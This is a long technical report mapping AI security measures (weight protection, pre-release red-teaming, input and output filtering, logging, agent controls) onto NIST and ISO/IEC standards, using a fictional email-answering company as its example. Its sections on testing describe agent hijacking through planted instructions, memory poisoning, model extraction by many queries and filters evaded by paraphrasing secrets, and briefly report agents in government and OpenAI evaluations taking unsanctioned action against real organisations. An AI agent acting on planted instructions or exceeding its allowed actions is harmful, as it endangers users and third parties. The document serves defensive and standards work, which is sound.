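Vetting the training data achieves little if an intruder can edit the training code, and it doesn't prevent theft of the finished model. According to RAND (2024), the weights are the main target because a thief who has them can use the model without the data, algorithms and computing power needed to train it. The thief needs only enough computing power to answer queries and the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. Nobody can then restrict or monitor what the thief does with the model. RAND reports that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked.

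### Protecting a training run

Suppose the company whose model answers customers' email retrains it every month on a rented cluster. Engineers write the training code on their laptops. The training pipeline runs this code, saves a copy of the weights every few hours and puts the final version in a model registry, from which the live service loads its models. The table lists the closest matches in the NIST and ISO/IEC standards for the main protections.

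| Measure | SP 800-218A | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the training environment | PO.5.1 | SC-07, SC-39 | 8.22, 8.31 |
| Give each pipeline its own identity | PO.5.1.R3 | AC-06 | 5.16, 8.3 |
| Keep secrets out of code and logs | PO.5.1.R6 | IA-05(07) | 5.17 |
| Set a configuration baseline | PO.5.1.R5 | CM-02 | 8.9 |
| Control changes to the model registry | PO.5.1.R4, PS.2.1 | CM-05 | 8.4, in part |
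| Encrypt the weights and allow only indirect access | PS.1.1.R4, PS.1.3 | SC-28, in part | 8.24, in part |

PO.5 lists AI model training as a separate environment, alongside development, build, test and distribution. Annex A 8.31 lists only development, test and production. A training cluster doesn't fit neatly into any of these three, because it runs experimental code on real customer data. A company could separate those three environments and still leave the cluster on the same network as the engineers' laptops, so the crosswalk should state where the cluster belongs.

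SC-07 has a similar gap. It covers traffic at the system's outer boundary and at "key internal managed interfaces", but the organisation decides which interfaces are key. SC-39 stops running programs from accessing each other's memory but doesn't stop the machine's administrator, who works for another company if the cluster is rented.

Separate pipeline identities, as in the earlier least-privilege example, work only if their secrets (the passwords, keys or tokens that programs present to prove their identity) stay private. Engineers sometimes paste a secret into a notebook while debugging and forget it, and anyone who finds it can then act as the pipeline. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring every environment for secrets in plain text. A scanner that reads only the code repository would miss secrets in notebooks and training logs.

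CM-02 requires a documented baseline configuration. In its January outline, NIST advises extending the baseline to machine learning frameworks, data and pipeline configurations, and the model's own configuration. For the email company, that would include the version of the training library, the settings of the data filter and the name of the base model. Under CM-04, NIST points out that even a small configuration change can alter a model's behaviour significantly. An intruder who changes the name of the base model, for example, replaces the model without touching the data. A baseline that records only operating systems and firewalls may satisfy the wording of CM-02 and Annex A 8.9, but it wouldn't reveal that change.

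CM-05 restricts who can change the registry, and Booth and colleagues add monitoring and digital signatures. These measures make it harder to swap one model for another, but they do little against theft, because copying a file doesn't alter it. Annex A 8.4 covers access to source code, development tools and software libraries. It applies to weights only if the company treats them as code, as PS.1.1.R1 does, and the crosswalk should include that condition.

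Encrypting stored model weights, which falls under NIST control SC-28, protects them if someone steals a disk. It does not stop a thief who logs in as an engineer, because the system decrypts the file for that account, and the cluster must decrypt the weights anyway to use them. Protection therefore depends on who can obtain the key. With indirect access, only the training and inference services hold the key, and people send requests to those services without opening the file.

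NIST's project page lists model weights and configuration settings among the components its overlays will address, but the outline so far gives CM-05, SC-28 and SC-39 by name only. It also applies SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration, to deployment and maintenance but not to training, on the grounds that ordinary IT methods may be enough then. This is a poor fit for a large language model, whose training cluster may hold complete copies of the weights for months, though it may be reasonable for a model that predicts machine failures.

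### Recommendations and considerations

The profile's strongest suggestion about weights, PS.1.1.C1, is only a consideration: "Consider preventing all human access to model weights." A company can satisfy it by briefly discussing the idea and rejecting it. A supplier that claims to follow the profile on weights should be able to show what it decided about C1 and how it carries out the recommendation on indirect access, PS.1.1.R4.

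Two more of the stricter ideas are also considerations. PS.1.1.C2 suggests doing all model development in approved environments, and PO.5.1.C1 suggests separating execution environments from one another "to the extent feasible".

PS.1.3.R4 recommends practices proportionate to the risk, such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorisation (where several people must approve an action) and air-gapped environments (which have no connection to outside networks). This list makes R4 look tougher, but the measures are only examples, so a developer that only hashes its weights could claim to follow it, as could one that keeps them in an air-gapped vault. Compliance is easier to check for PS.1.3.R1, which recommends keeping weights separate from training data, and PS.1.1.R3, which recommends storing reward models separately from both.

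### How capable a thief the controls would stop

SC-07(10) begins "Prevent the exfiltration of information" but does not specify what kind of attacker the defences must stop. A developer could therefore mark the control as implemented after testing its defences only against an amateur. SP 800-53, SP 800-218A and Annex A all lack a scale of attackers' ability.

In 2024, RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill and set out a benchmark of security measures for each. Security level 3 (SL3) means that a system could probably withstand attackers in the third category.

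| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

SL5, the highest security level, is a very large step up from the level below it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attack to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion.

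RAND built the scale from written sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct attack vectors in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND generally included a vector only if it found evidence of real use or if several experts vouched for it. The experts estimated how feasible the vectors were for each category of attacker, but most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND published rough averages. The levels, including SL4, are therefore informed judgements rather than measurements of resistance to attack.

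The scale is also limited to theft, copying and mimicry of weights. A developer at a high level on the scale could still be vulnerable to sabotage, which PS.1.3 also covers.

RAND's levels help to interpret the profile. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't need free read access to the full weights, and it covers copy-resistant interfaces under SL3. A developer that lets its researchers download weights directly, contrary to PS.1.1.R4, would therefore struggle to justify claiming SL3. Following R4 isn't enough to reach SL3, which has many other requirements.

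Training methods need separate treatment from weights because an engineer can disclose a technique in conversation, which isn't possible with terabytes of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five parallel levels for the techniques behind a model and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques, so a supplier that quotes a level should specify which asset it means.

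### Level 5 as an SP 800-53 overlay

Thiergart and colleagues have begun to map SL5 to specific NIST SP 800-53 controls in a version 0.1 draft dated March 2026. The draft reproduces NIST's control text unchanged and adds parameter values and guidance, so an assessor who knows SP 800-53 can see what is new. The design starts with an air-gapped network for the whole development operation. This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated zones for the systems that need direct access to the most sensitive weights.

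| Control | What NIST requires | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| CM-07(05) | Run only authorised software | Only tested and signed code in an enclave, with no interactive coding |
| SC-07(10) | Prevent exfiltration and test for it | A hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave an enclave |
| SC-28(03) | Protect stored cryptographic keys | Keys in a secure element on the AI chip, which the host computer can't read |
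| SC-32 | Partition the system | Enclaves as separate physical and logical domains |

The rate limit is the most distinctive idea, because it should work even if nobody notices the theft. At one megabit per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut that to about 46 days, so the developer has to allow for compression when setting the limit. The same connection can carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, so the model can still do useful work. The method fails if the model is small or has to send out large volumes of data, and Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls in those cases.

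Even this draft still requires two people, including at least one specially vetted custodian, to authorise operations on the weights. This requirement is closer to the profile's mention of multi-party authorisation than to PS.1.1.C1.

A supplier can't yet use this overlay to claim full conformity with SL5. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and leaves most other controls to existing high-security baselines and later versions. Some of the hardware it calls for isn't available. For example, the draft requires the AI chip to enforce memory isolation alone, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips isolation depends partly on the host's processor. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

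### What developers say about their level

Developers' public statements in 2025 and 2026 have mostly described measures and plans, which makes it hard to place a company on RAND's scale. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had applied its ASL-3 security standard to a new model. ASL is Anthropic's own scale, so the announcement isn't evidence that the company meets RAND's SL3, despite the matching number.

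Gekker and colleagues report broad interest in confidential computing, which runs a model inside an isolated part of the hardware so that even the machine's operator can't read it. OpenAI has called for extending it to AI chips, Anthropic has published a joint white paper on it, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. These statements show the direction the companies favor, but not how they protect the weights today.

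The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic are among the contributors to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues state that this doesn't necessarily mean they endorse it, and it doesn't mean that either company meets its requirements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the plausible guess that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

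Gekker and colleagues write that organisations and regulators lack practical ways to check compliance with AI security frameworks, including RAND's. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and describe the first as the peak of current practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A buyer who hears "we are at SL3" should ask which attack vectors the developer tested, who played the attacker and when. The date matters because defences that stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop the same gang now. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen less well-resourced attackers.

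### The cost to research speed

Strict protection slows research, though it is hard to quantify by how much. Under the SL5 draft, code for examining the inside of a protected model has to be tested and signed before a researcher can run it, so an idea that once took ten minutes to check might take a day. Each enclave also has to fit in one building, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

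Keeping the enclaves small limits the disruption to research. Lower-risk models and most experiments stay outside, where researchers can run code that hasn't had full human review, as long as they confine it. How much this helps depends on how often researchers need the protected weights themselves, which probably varies a lot between teams.

The field-wide agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026 treats speed as a design requirement. It calls for training-phase standards that have a negligible effect on throughput and limit the added delay at each stage. It also proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and perform all computation on them, with a suggested target of less than 10% slowdown. Current work on confidential computing concentrates on answering queries, so developers have less existing work to draw on for training, and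 the full module is probably several years away.

The experts' rankings show the same tension. They ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and the weight module eighth, but neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which accounts for difficulty. Setting AI security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness. One proposed project is to specify concretely what SL3 to SL5 require, which suggests that the levels are still too loosely defined for an assessor to apply consistently.

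For most organisations the choice is easier than this debate implies, because separate identities, scans for secrets, signed models and a service between people and the weights take up little of researchers' time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that a company can probably reach level 3 for its techniques and still look like an ordinary company. Levels 4 and 5, however, could involve shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, some of which may need government help. The email company has no reason to go that far, and if it adapts someone else's model, the original developer has far more to lose than it does.

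The decision is harder for a leading developer, and waiting could leave it unable to adopt SL5 quickly, because secure buildings take years to plan and chip makers fix a chip's security features long before it goes on sale. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to prepare now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This lets developers postpone most of the disruption to their research, but they have to pay for the buildings and hardware before they know whether they will need them.

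## Security testing before release

Developers have to test how the finished system responds to attacks through its ordinary inputs, because access controls and hashes only limit who can copy the model or tamper with it. These tests are fairly easy to match to the NIST and ISO/IEC standards, most of which cover testing in some form, but it is much harder to judge how much a passed test proves.

### The steps and their clauses

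The table lists, in a sensible order, the steps the company could take before releasing a retrained version of the model that answers customers' email. It also gives the closest NIST or ISO/IEC match for each step.

| Step | SP 800-218A | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model the threats | PW.1.1 | SA-11(02) | None specific; the risk assessment in clause 6.1.2 is closest | None specific |
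| Scan code and model files | PW.7.1, PW.7.2 | RA-05 | 8.8; 8.29, in part | A.6.2.4, in part |
| Attack the model | PW.8.1, PW.8.2 | SA-11(05), in part | 8.29 | A.6.2.4 |
| Run a penetration test on the whole system | PW.8.1, PW.8.2 | CA-08 | 8.29; 8.34 for live systems | A.6.2.4, in part |
| Apply a release threshold | PO.4.1 | SA-15(01) | 8.29, in part | A.6.2.4 |
| Retest after a change | PW.8.2.R2 | CM-04(01), RA-05 | 8.29, in part | A.6.2.4, in part |

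Of the six SP 800-53 entries, only RA-05 is in the moderate baseline. A company that adopts that baseline commits to vulnerability scanning and, under the base control SA-11, to developer testing in general terms, but not to a penetration test or a release threshold.

A threat model sets out who might attack the system, through which inputs and for what gain. Later tests will probably miss anything it leaves out. Under PW.1.1, Booth and colleagues also suggest checking that the AI model doesn't make significant security decisions without a person involved. The email company's model, for example, shouldn't decide on its own whether a customer has proved their identity. In its January outline, NIST advises developers to keep updating the threat model from development through deployment, and assumes the same methods apply whether the company or a supplier built the system.

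PW.7 is nominally about human-readable code, but its AI-specific advice is to scan all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. This combines two different tasks. Some model file formats can run code when a program loads them, and a scanner can look for that code, but finding a backdoor in the weights takes other methods. A company that says it scanned a model should therefore specify which task it did. Annex A 8.8, on managing technical vulnerabilities, fits known flaws in software libraries much better than hidden behaviour in weights.

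Next, testers try to make the model do what the threat model rules out. The evidence from this step belongs under PW.8.2, which covers designing and running the tests, recording the results and tracking the faults. PW.8.1 is a weak citation because it covers deciding whether to test and which types of test to use. Booth and colleagues list red teaming and adversarial testing there as options, alongside unit tests.

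A penetration test also covers everything around the model, including its tools, accounts and web interface. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's work with NIST turned up two flaws in the company's systems for AI agents, which its engineers at first considered useless to an attacker because of other safeguards. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known technique for hijacking agents, which could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. A test of the model alone would probably have missed the flaws, which is why penetration testing needs to be a separate step. A conventional penetration test might still have dismissed them. OpenAI says its work with the US and UK institutes includes end-to-end testing of products.

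In SP 800-53, SA-11(05) is a requirement that an organisation places on the developer to do penetration testing, while CA-08 covers penetration tests that the organisation arranges on its own system. If the email company rents its model, it can produce evidence for CA-08 but has to ask the supplier for evidence on SA-11(05). Annex A 8.34 is easy to misuse here because it covers planning and agreeing tests so that they don't damage live systems, and a company can satisfy it without finding any flaws.

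### Keeping the test contained

CM-04(01) calls for examining changes in a separate environment before they reach the live system. For ordinary software, this mainly protects the live system from bad changes, but an environment for testing agents also has to keep the model from acting on the outside world. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

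In October, three months after agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company's systems, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include technical controls before a test, monitoring during it, and stronger containment before agents resume work after an incident. They are mainly for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The email company can take a simpler precaution by making sure its test copy cannot send real email or issue real refunds.

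### What 100 failed attacks prove

The same attack on a language model can fail once and succeed the next time, so a test is a sample of the model's behavior, and the sample size limits what the company can conclude.

Suppose testers make 100 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a true probability *p* of success, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives

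*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

A system against which almost 3% of attacks succeed would still pass this test one time in 20, so that rate is the 95% upper limit on the true success rate. When no attacks succeed, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper limit on the true rate | Successes per million requests if all are attacks | Successes per million requests if one in 1,000 is an attack |
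|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 | 30 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 1 |

The last two columns show the worst case consistent with the test results, and the true number could be zero. The last column is usually more realistic because most of the email company's customers aren't attacking it, but an attacker who automates the work could push the number closer to the figure in the second-to-last column. The company might tolerate 30 wrongful refunds, but probably not sending 30 customers' account details to strangers.

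The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the system will face. A tester who repeats one attack 100 times has measured only that attack. Real attackers drop what fails and repeat what works, so the true rate in use could be well above the upper limit from a test with unrepresentative attacks.

### What happens when attackers adapt

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed to include "Super Intelligence", measured this effect in an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes the tests. Each test gave the agent a legitimate task and planted a harmful instruction in the data it had to read. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings,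 including an office workspace and a bank.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from UK AISI then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tested them on tasks they had held back, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system. A developer that ran only the existing attacks could have reported the 11% rate accurately but still understated the risk by a factor of about seven.

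CAISI also tested whether repeating attacks made them more likely to succeed. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all five tasks. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks were much more likely to succeed than others, which the average hides. The tasks also differed greatly in severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at results for each task as well as the average.

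Newer tests also show that a good result against known attacks is weak evidence that a model is secure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI drew on 31 public hijacking attacks, chose the most effective for each combination of harmful task and type of planted data, and never hijacked the model. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models that CAISI tested, but fewer than the closed US models. This ranking is tentative because the second test covered only one harmful task and one way of delivering the attack.

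Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models of the time, made by 464 people competing for prizes. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, which suggests that participants weren't running out of workable attacks. Even at a 0.5% success rate, a million attempts would produce about 5,000 successes.

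Those rates don't apply directly to a live product. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks made in a single turn. But in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user, so the rates leave out some attacks that caused harm without being hidden.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 8,648 of those succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure, so the report has to define what counts as an attempt.

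A small company can still start its testing with attacks that others have developed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks developed against more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. Attacks that have beaten a more resistant model therefore make a more demanding starting set than attacks known to work only on a less resistant one. Dziemian and colleagues have published their test environment and offer evaluation against their full benchmark on request. The company should then adapt the attacks to its own product.

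### Setting the release threshold

None of these standards sets a pass mark. PO.4.1 recommends defining criteria for security checks, and A.6.2.4 requires an organisation to document how it verifies and validates an AI system and the criteria it uses. Under NIST's draft guidance for SA-15(01), organisations should not deploy a model that misses the quality metrics they have set. An organisation that sets a very lenient metric could satisfy all three.

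It is reasonable to leave the acceptable failure rate open because it depends on the system's impact level. As a result, though, a buyer learns almost nothing from the claim that a system "passed security testing" unless the threshold is also given.

The email company can calculate the highest attack success rate it can allow from the loss it would accept. Suppose it caps each refund at $50, expects 2,000 attack emails a year and would accept losing $1,000 a year. It can then allow 20 successful attacks, or 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 test attempts with no successes, 473 with one or 628 with two. Comparing only the observed rate with the 1% threshold would be too lenient. One success in 100 attempts is an observed rate of 1%, but the upper confidence limit is about 4.7%.

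The company should choose the threshold and the number of attempts before testing starts. Otherwise, testers could keep testing until they got a good result. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. A stopping rule like this is reasonable if the company adopts it in advance and describes it in the report.

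Sampling can't support very strict thresholds. Showing that an attack succeeds less than once in a million attempts would take about three million attempts without a success, and the result would still apply only to similar attacks. For severe harms, changing the design is better. If ordinary code enforces the $50 cap, or an employee must approve each refund before it goes out, testers can check that control as they would any other software. An attack may still manipulate the model, but the company no longer has to rely on the model to enforce the limit.

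PO.4.1 also suggests considering human approval for security checks that exceed risk-based thresholds. The company could use this for exceptions by having a named manager accept the risk in writing. An assessor should ask how many of the last ten releases needed an exception, because the threshold has little effect if most of them did.

### Which changes call for a retest

The two conditions for a retest in PW.8.2.R2, retraining and a new data source, are too narrow for most products. Neither applies when the company gives the same model a new tool or rewrites its system prompt, even though a previously harmless attack might then be able to move money. The draft parameters for RA-05 are broader, but they concern scanning. The company needs its own list of retest triggers, which should include changes to prompts, tools, filters and permissions, and any supplier update to a rented model.

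Automated tests make frequent retesting practical, and Booth and colleagues suggest building them into the development pipeline. Rerunning old attacks shows whether a known weakness has returned but provides little information about new ones, so after a major change someone should also try new attacks. Section RV.1.2 of the profile recommends relying mainly on automation for continuing tests and involving people as needed.

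### NIST's guidance on evaluation

NIST's evaluation guidance covers measurement better than adversarial testing. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, an initial public draft from January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version. A company could use the draft when testing against a fixed set of attacks with automatic scoring, but it doesn't cover red teaming by people who change their approach as they learn. CAISI expects to produce guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

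International guidance has a similar gap. NAAIMES (2026), a document on evaluation practice from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing. It also leaves agent evaluations to other documents, including AI 800-2, because these evaluations raise extra questions about reliability and how the test environment is configured.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators state which statistical model they use. It demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which can separate sources of variation in the results, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure ability, but the same approach should suit attack results. A simple percentage treats 25 attempts at one scenario the same as one attempt at each of 25 scenarios, although the repeated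 attempts usually reveal less about the overall success rate.

Two other NIST documents are currently less useful for a crosswalk. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* is a 2025 outline for an overall framework that would fit alongside ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft, SP 2400-801, open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A model could give an attacker no uplift and still be easy to hijack, so a supplier shouldn't cite an uplift evaluation as a test of the product's own security.

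### What an assessor needs in a test report

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a good example in several ways. It gives error bars and explains that CAISI selected attacks using one set of scenarios and tested them on another. It states which evaluations had the developers' system-level safeguards switched on. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and warns that tests through the developer's online service could give different results. It also reproduced some of the developer's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up.

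The email company doesn't need a report on that scale, but an assessor should be able to find the following.

| Item | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| System tested | Model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and active safeguards |
| Scope | The threat model, and any attacks in it that the testers left out |
| Attacks | Whether they were public or adapted to this system, who developed them and how much time they spent |
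| Attempts | The number for each scenario, including repeats, and the rule for stopping |
| Definition of success | The harmful result that counts, and how the testers detected it |
| Results | Successes, attempts and the upper limit for each harmful task |
| Decision | The threshold, the date the company set it, and who approved any exception |
| Faults | What the testers found, what the company fixed and the result of the retest |
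| Validity | The test date and the changes that would make the results out of date |

Testers need to define success especially carefully when another model does the scoring. In the competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the visible reply from 0 to 10. The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A transaction log is better evidence of a refund than a model's score. Where only a model can judge, testers should report how often the model agreed with a person on a sample of cases.

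An assessor can also ask the company to rerun a few recorded attacks, including some that succeeded before a fix. The company will need to have kept the exact inputs and the tested configuration, and to have restricted access to them because they show how to attack the product. The results may not match exactly because outputs vary, but if an attack that was recorded as failing 300 times succeeds twice in the first ten attempts, either the system has changed or the original record is wrong.

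## Securing AI systems in use

Tests before release cover one configuration of a system and the attacks the testers knew about. After release, attackers try new methods, customers ask new questions and suppliers change the model. SP 800-218A mostly does not cover operation, so the closest matching controls for protecting a live system are in SP 800-53 and Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001.

| Practice | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | What a nominal match can miss |
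|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate users and services | IA-02, IA-08, IA-09 | 5.16, 8.5 | An agent that logs in as an employee |
| Check inputs | SI-10 | 8.26, in part | Hostile instructions in valid text |
| Filter outputs | SI-15 | 8.12, in part | Harmful tool calls |
| Limit query rates | SC-06; SC-05(03), in part | 8.6, in part | An attacker with many accounts |
| Watch for extraction and drift | SI-04(02), SC-07(10), CA-07 | 8.16 | Anything slow |
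| Log | AU-02, AU-03 | 8.15 | Prompts, tool calls and model versions |
| Control updates | CM-03, CM-04 | 8.32 | Changes that someone else makes |
| Respond to incidents | IR-04 | 5.24 to 5.28 | Harm without an attacker |
| Retire the model | AC-02, MP-06 | 5.18, 8.10 | Forgotten keys, memories and copies |

Five of these entries (IA-09, SI-15, SC-05(03), SC-06 and SC-07(10)) are outside the moderate baseline. A company that adopts only the baseline has therefore not committed to filtering outputs or limiting queries.

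### Checking inputs and outputs

SI-10 depends on the organisation being able to define a valid input. SP 800-53 gives the example of a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so "387" and "abc" are invalid. The company whose model answers customers' email can set similar rules for the sender's address, attachment type and order number, but no such rule separates a valid complaint from an invalid one.

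For the free text, the company can use a filter that estimates whether a message contains instructions aimed at the model. Suppose the company receives 200,000 emails a year, including 2,000 attacks, and the filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. The filter would miss 100 attacks. It would also flag 1,980 ordinary emails, slightly more than the 1,900 attacks it caught, so the company couldn't delete every flagged message without losing legitimate email.

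A better filter would improve these numbers but probably wouldn't eliminate the problem. FDD, a US think tank, told NIST that it may be impossible to fully remove a prompt injection once it is in a system (FDD, 2026). The crosswalk should therefore grade the filter as overlapping with SI-10 and state that it reduces prompt injection, not that it prevents it.

SI-15 has a similar limit, because it compares output with "expected content". A filter can reliably block a reply that contains another customer's account number or a link to an unknown website, but it is much less reliable if the model paraphrases a secret or spells it backwards.

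Tool calls are also outputs, and their fixed format makes them easier to check. Ordinary code can confirm that a refund request names a real order, that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in, and that the amount is below the limit. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 substantive comments that companies, researchers and trade groups sent to NIST in March 2026. Several commenters wanted at least one such deterministic check outside the model, and some cited tests in which adaptive attacks got past model-level defences more than 90% of the time.

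### Extraction and drift

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on what they want to extract. One well-chosen question may reveal the system prompt, so a company shouldn't put passwords or other secrets there. A few lucky answers may reveal a customer's details from the training data, so masking those details before training is more useful than limiting queries. Training an imitation of the model usually takes a large collection of its answers, so query limits help most against this attack.

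If an imitator needs 500,000 answers and the service allows 1,000 a day per account, the job takes 500 days with one account but only five with 100. The operator therefore has to look across accounts for signs such as shared payment details or prompts that work through a subject systematically. It can also return less information with each answer, for example by leaving out the probabilities the model gave to alternative words.

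SC-05(03) is a weak citation for query limits. It covers monitoring for denial-of-service attacks and checking that the system has enough resources, but an attacker who extracts a model slowly may never cause noticeable load. SC-06, which allocates resources by means such as quotas, is a closer match. SC-07(10) is relevant because extraction is a form of exfiltration, but a conventional tool that looks for large files leaving the network won't detect extraction through thousands of normal replies.

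Under SI-04(02), NIST proposes that monitoring tools detect activity outside the established parameters for a model's responses and alert staff according to severity. The company must first establish those parameters, preferably from a few weeks of normal use.

Drift happens too slowly for this kind of real-time alert to catch. If customers start asking about a new product, each email looks normal while the answers gradually get worse. The company could have staff score a random sample of replies every month and compare the result with the score at release. This fits CA-07 on continuous monitoring better than SI-04(02). None of these controls specifies a method. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. An assessor should ask what the company measures and how large a change would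 make it act.

### Logs and updates

AU-02 lets the organisation choose which events to log but requires it to explain why those events are enough to investigate an incident. For the email company, a log of who signed in and when would not be enough. To reconstruct a wrongful refund, an investigator needs the customer's message, any documents the model retrieved, the versions of the model and system prompt, each tool call with its result, and the name of anyone who approved the refund. These logs contain personal data, so they need access limits and their own deletion date.

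CM-03 and Annex A 8.32 require a company to review and approve changes, and CM-04 requires it to analyse their effects first. Engineers usually start this process by submitting a change request, but an AI system can change without one in at least three ways.

- The supplier of a rented model may update it under the same name. The company should specify a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and require notice of changes where it doesn't.
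- The operator of a remotely hosted tool can change what the tool does after the company has approved it. Anthropic (2026) points out that a locally installed tool is safer in this respect because the user can inspect a fixed version.
- Some agents save notes for later use. An attacker can plant a false "fact" in a document, the agent saves it, and the agent acts on it weeks later, long after the input filter cleared the document. Anthropic calls this memory poisoning and notes that an agent can also corrupt its own memory by saving a mistaken inference.

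The crosswalk should state whether the change process covers supplier updates, remote tools and stored memory, because a company could have a perfect record of approved changes and still miss all three.

### Controls for agents

The email system became an agent when the company let it look up orders and issue refunds. The most comprehensive government advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

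Under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The email agent reads private correspondence and moves money, so it arguably fails this condition however well the company secures it. A company that cites the guidance should either narrow the agent's job or explain why it departed from the advice.

| Practice | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | Limit of the match |
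|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | IA-09, AC-06 | 5.16 | The moderate baseline omits IA-09 |
| Permission for each tool | AC-03, AC-06; CM-07(05), in part | 8.3 | CM-07(05) covers programs on the company's own system, but not tools hosted elsewhere |
| Human approval | AC-03(02), in part | 5.3, in part | AC-03(02) requires two people, and an agent doesn't count as one |
| Records that name a person | AU-03, AU-10 | 8.15 | Only the high baseline includes AU-10, on non-repudiation |

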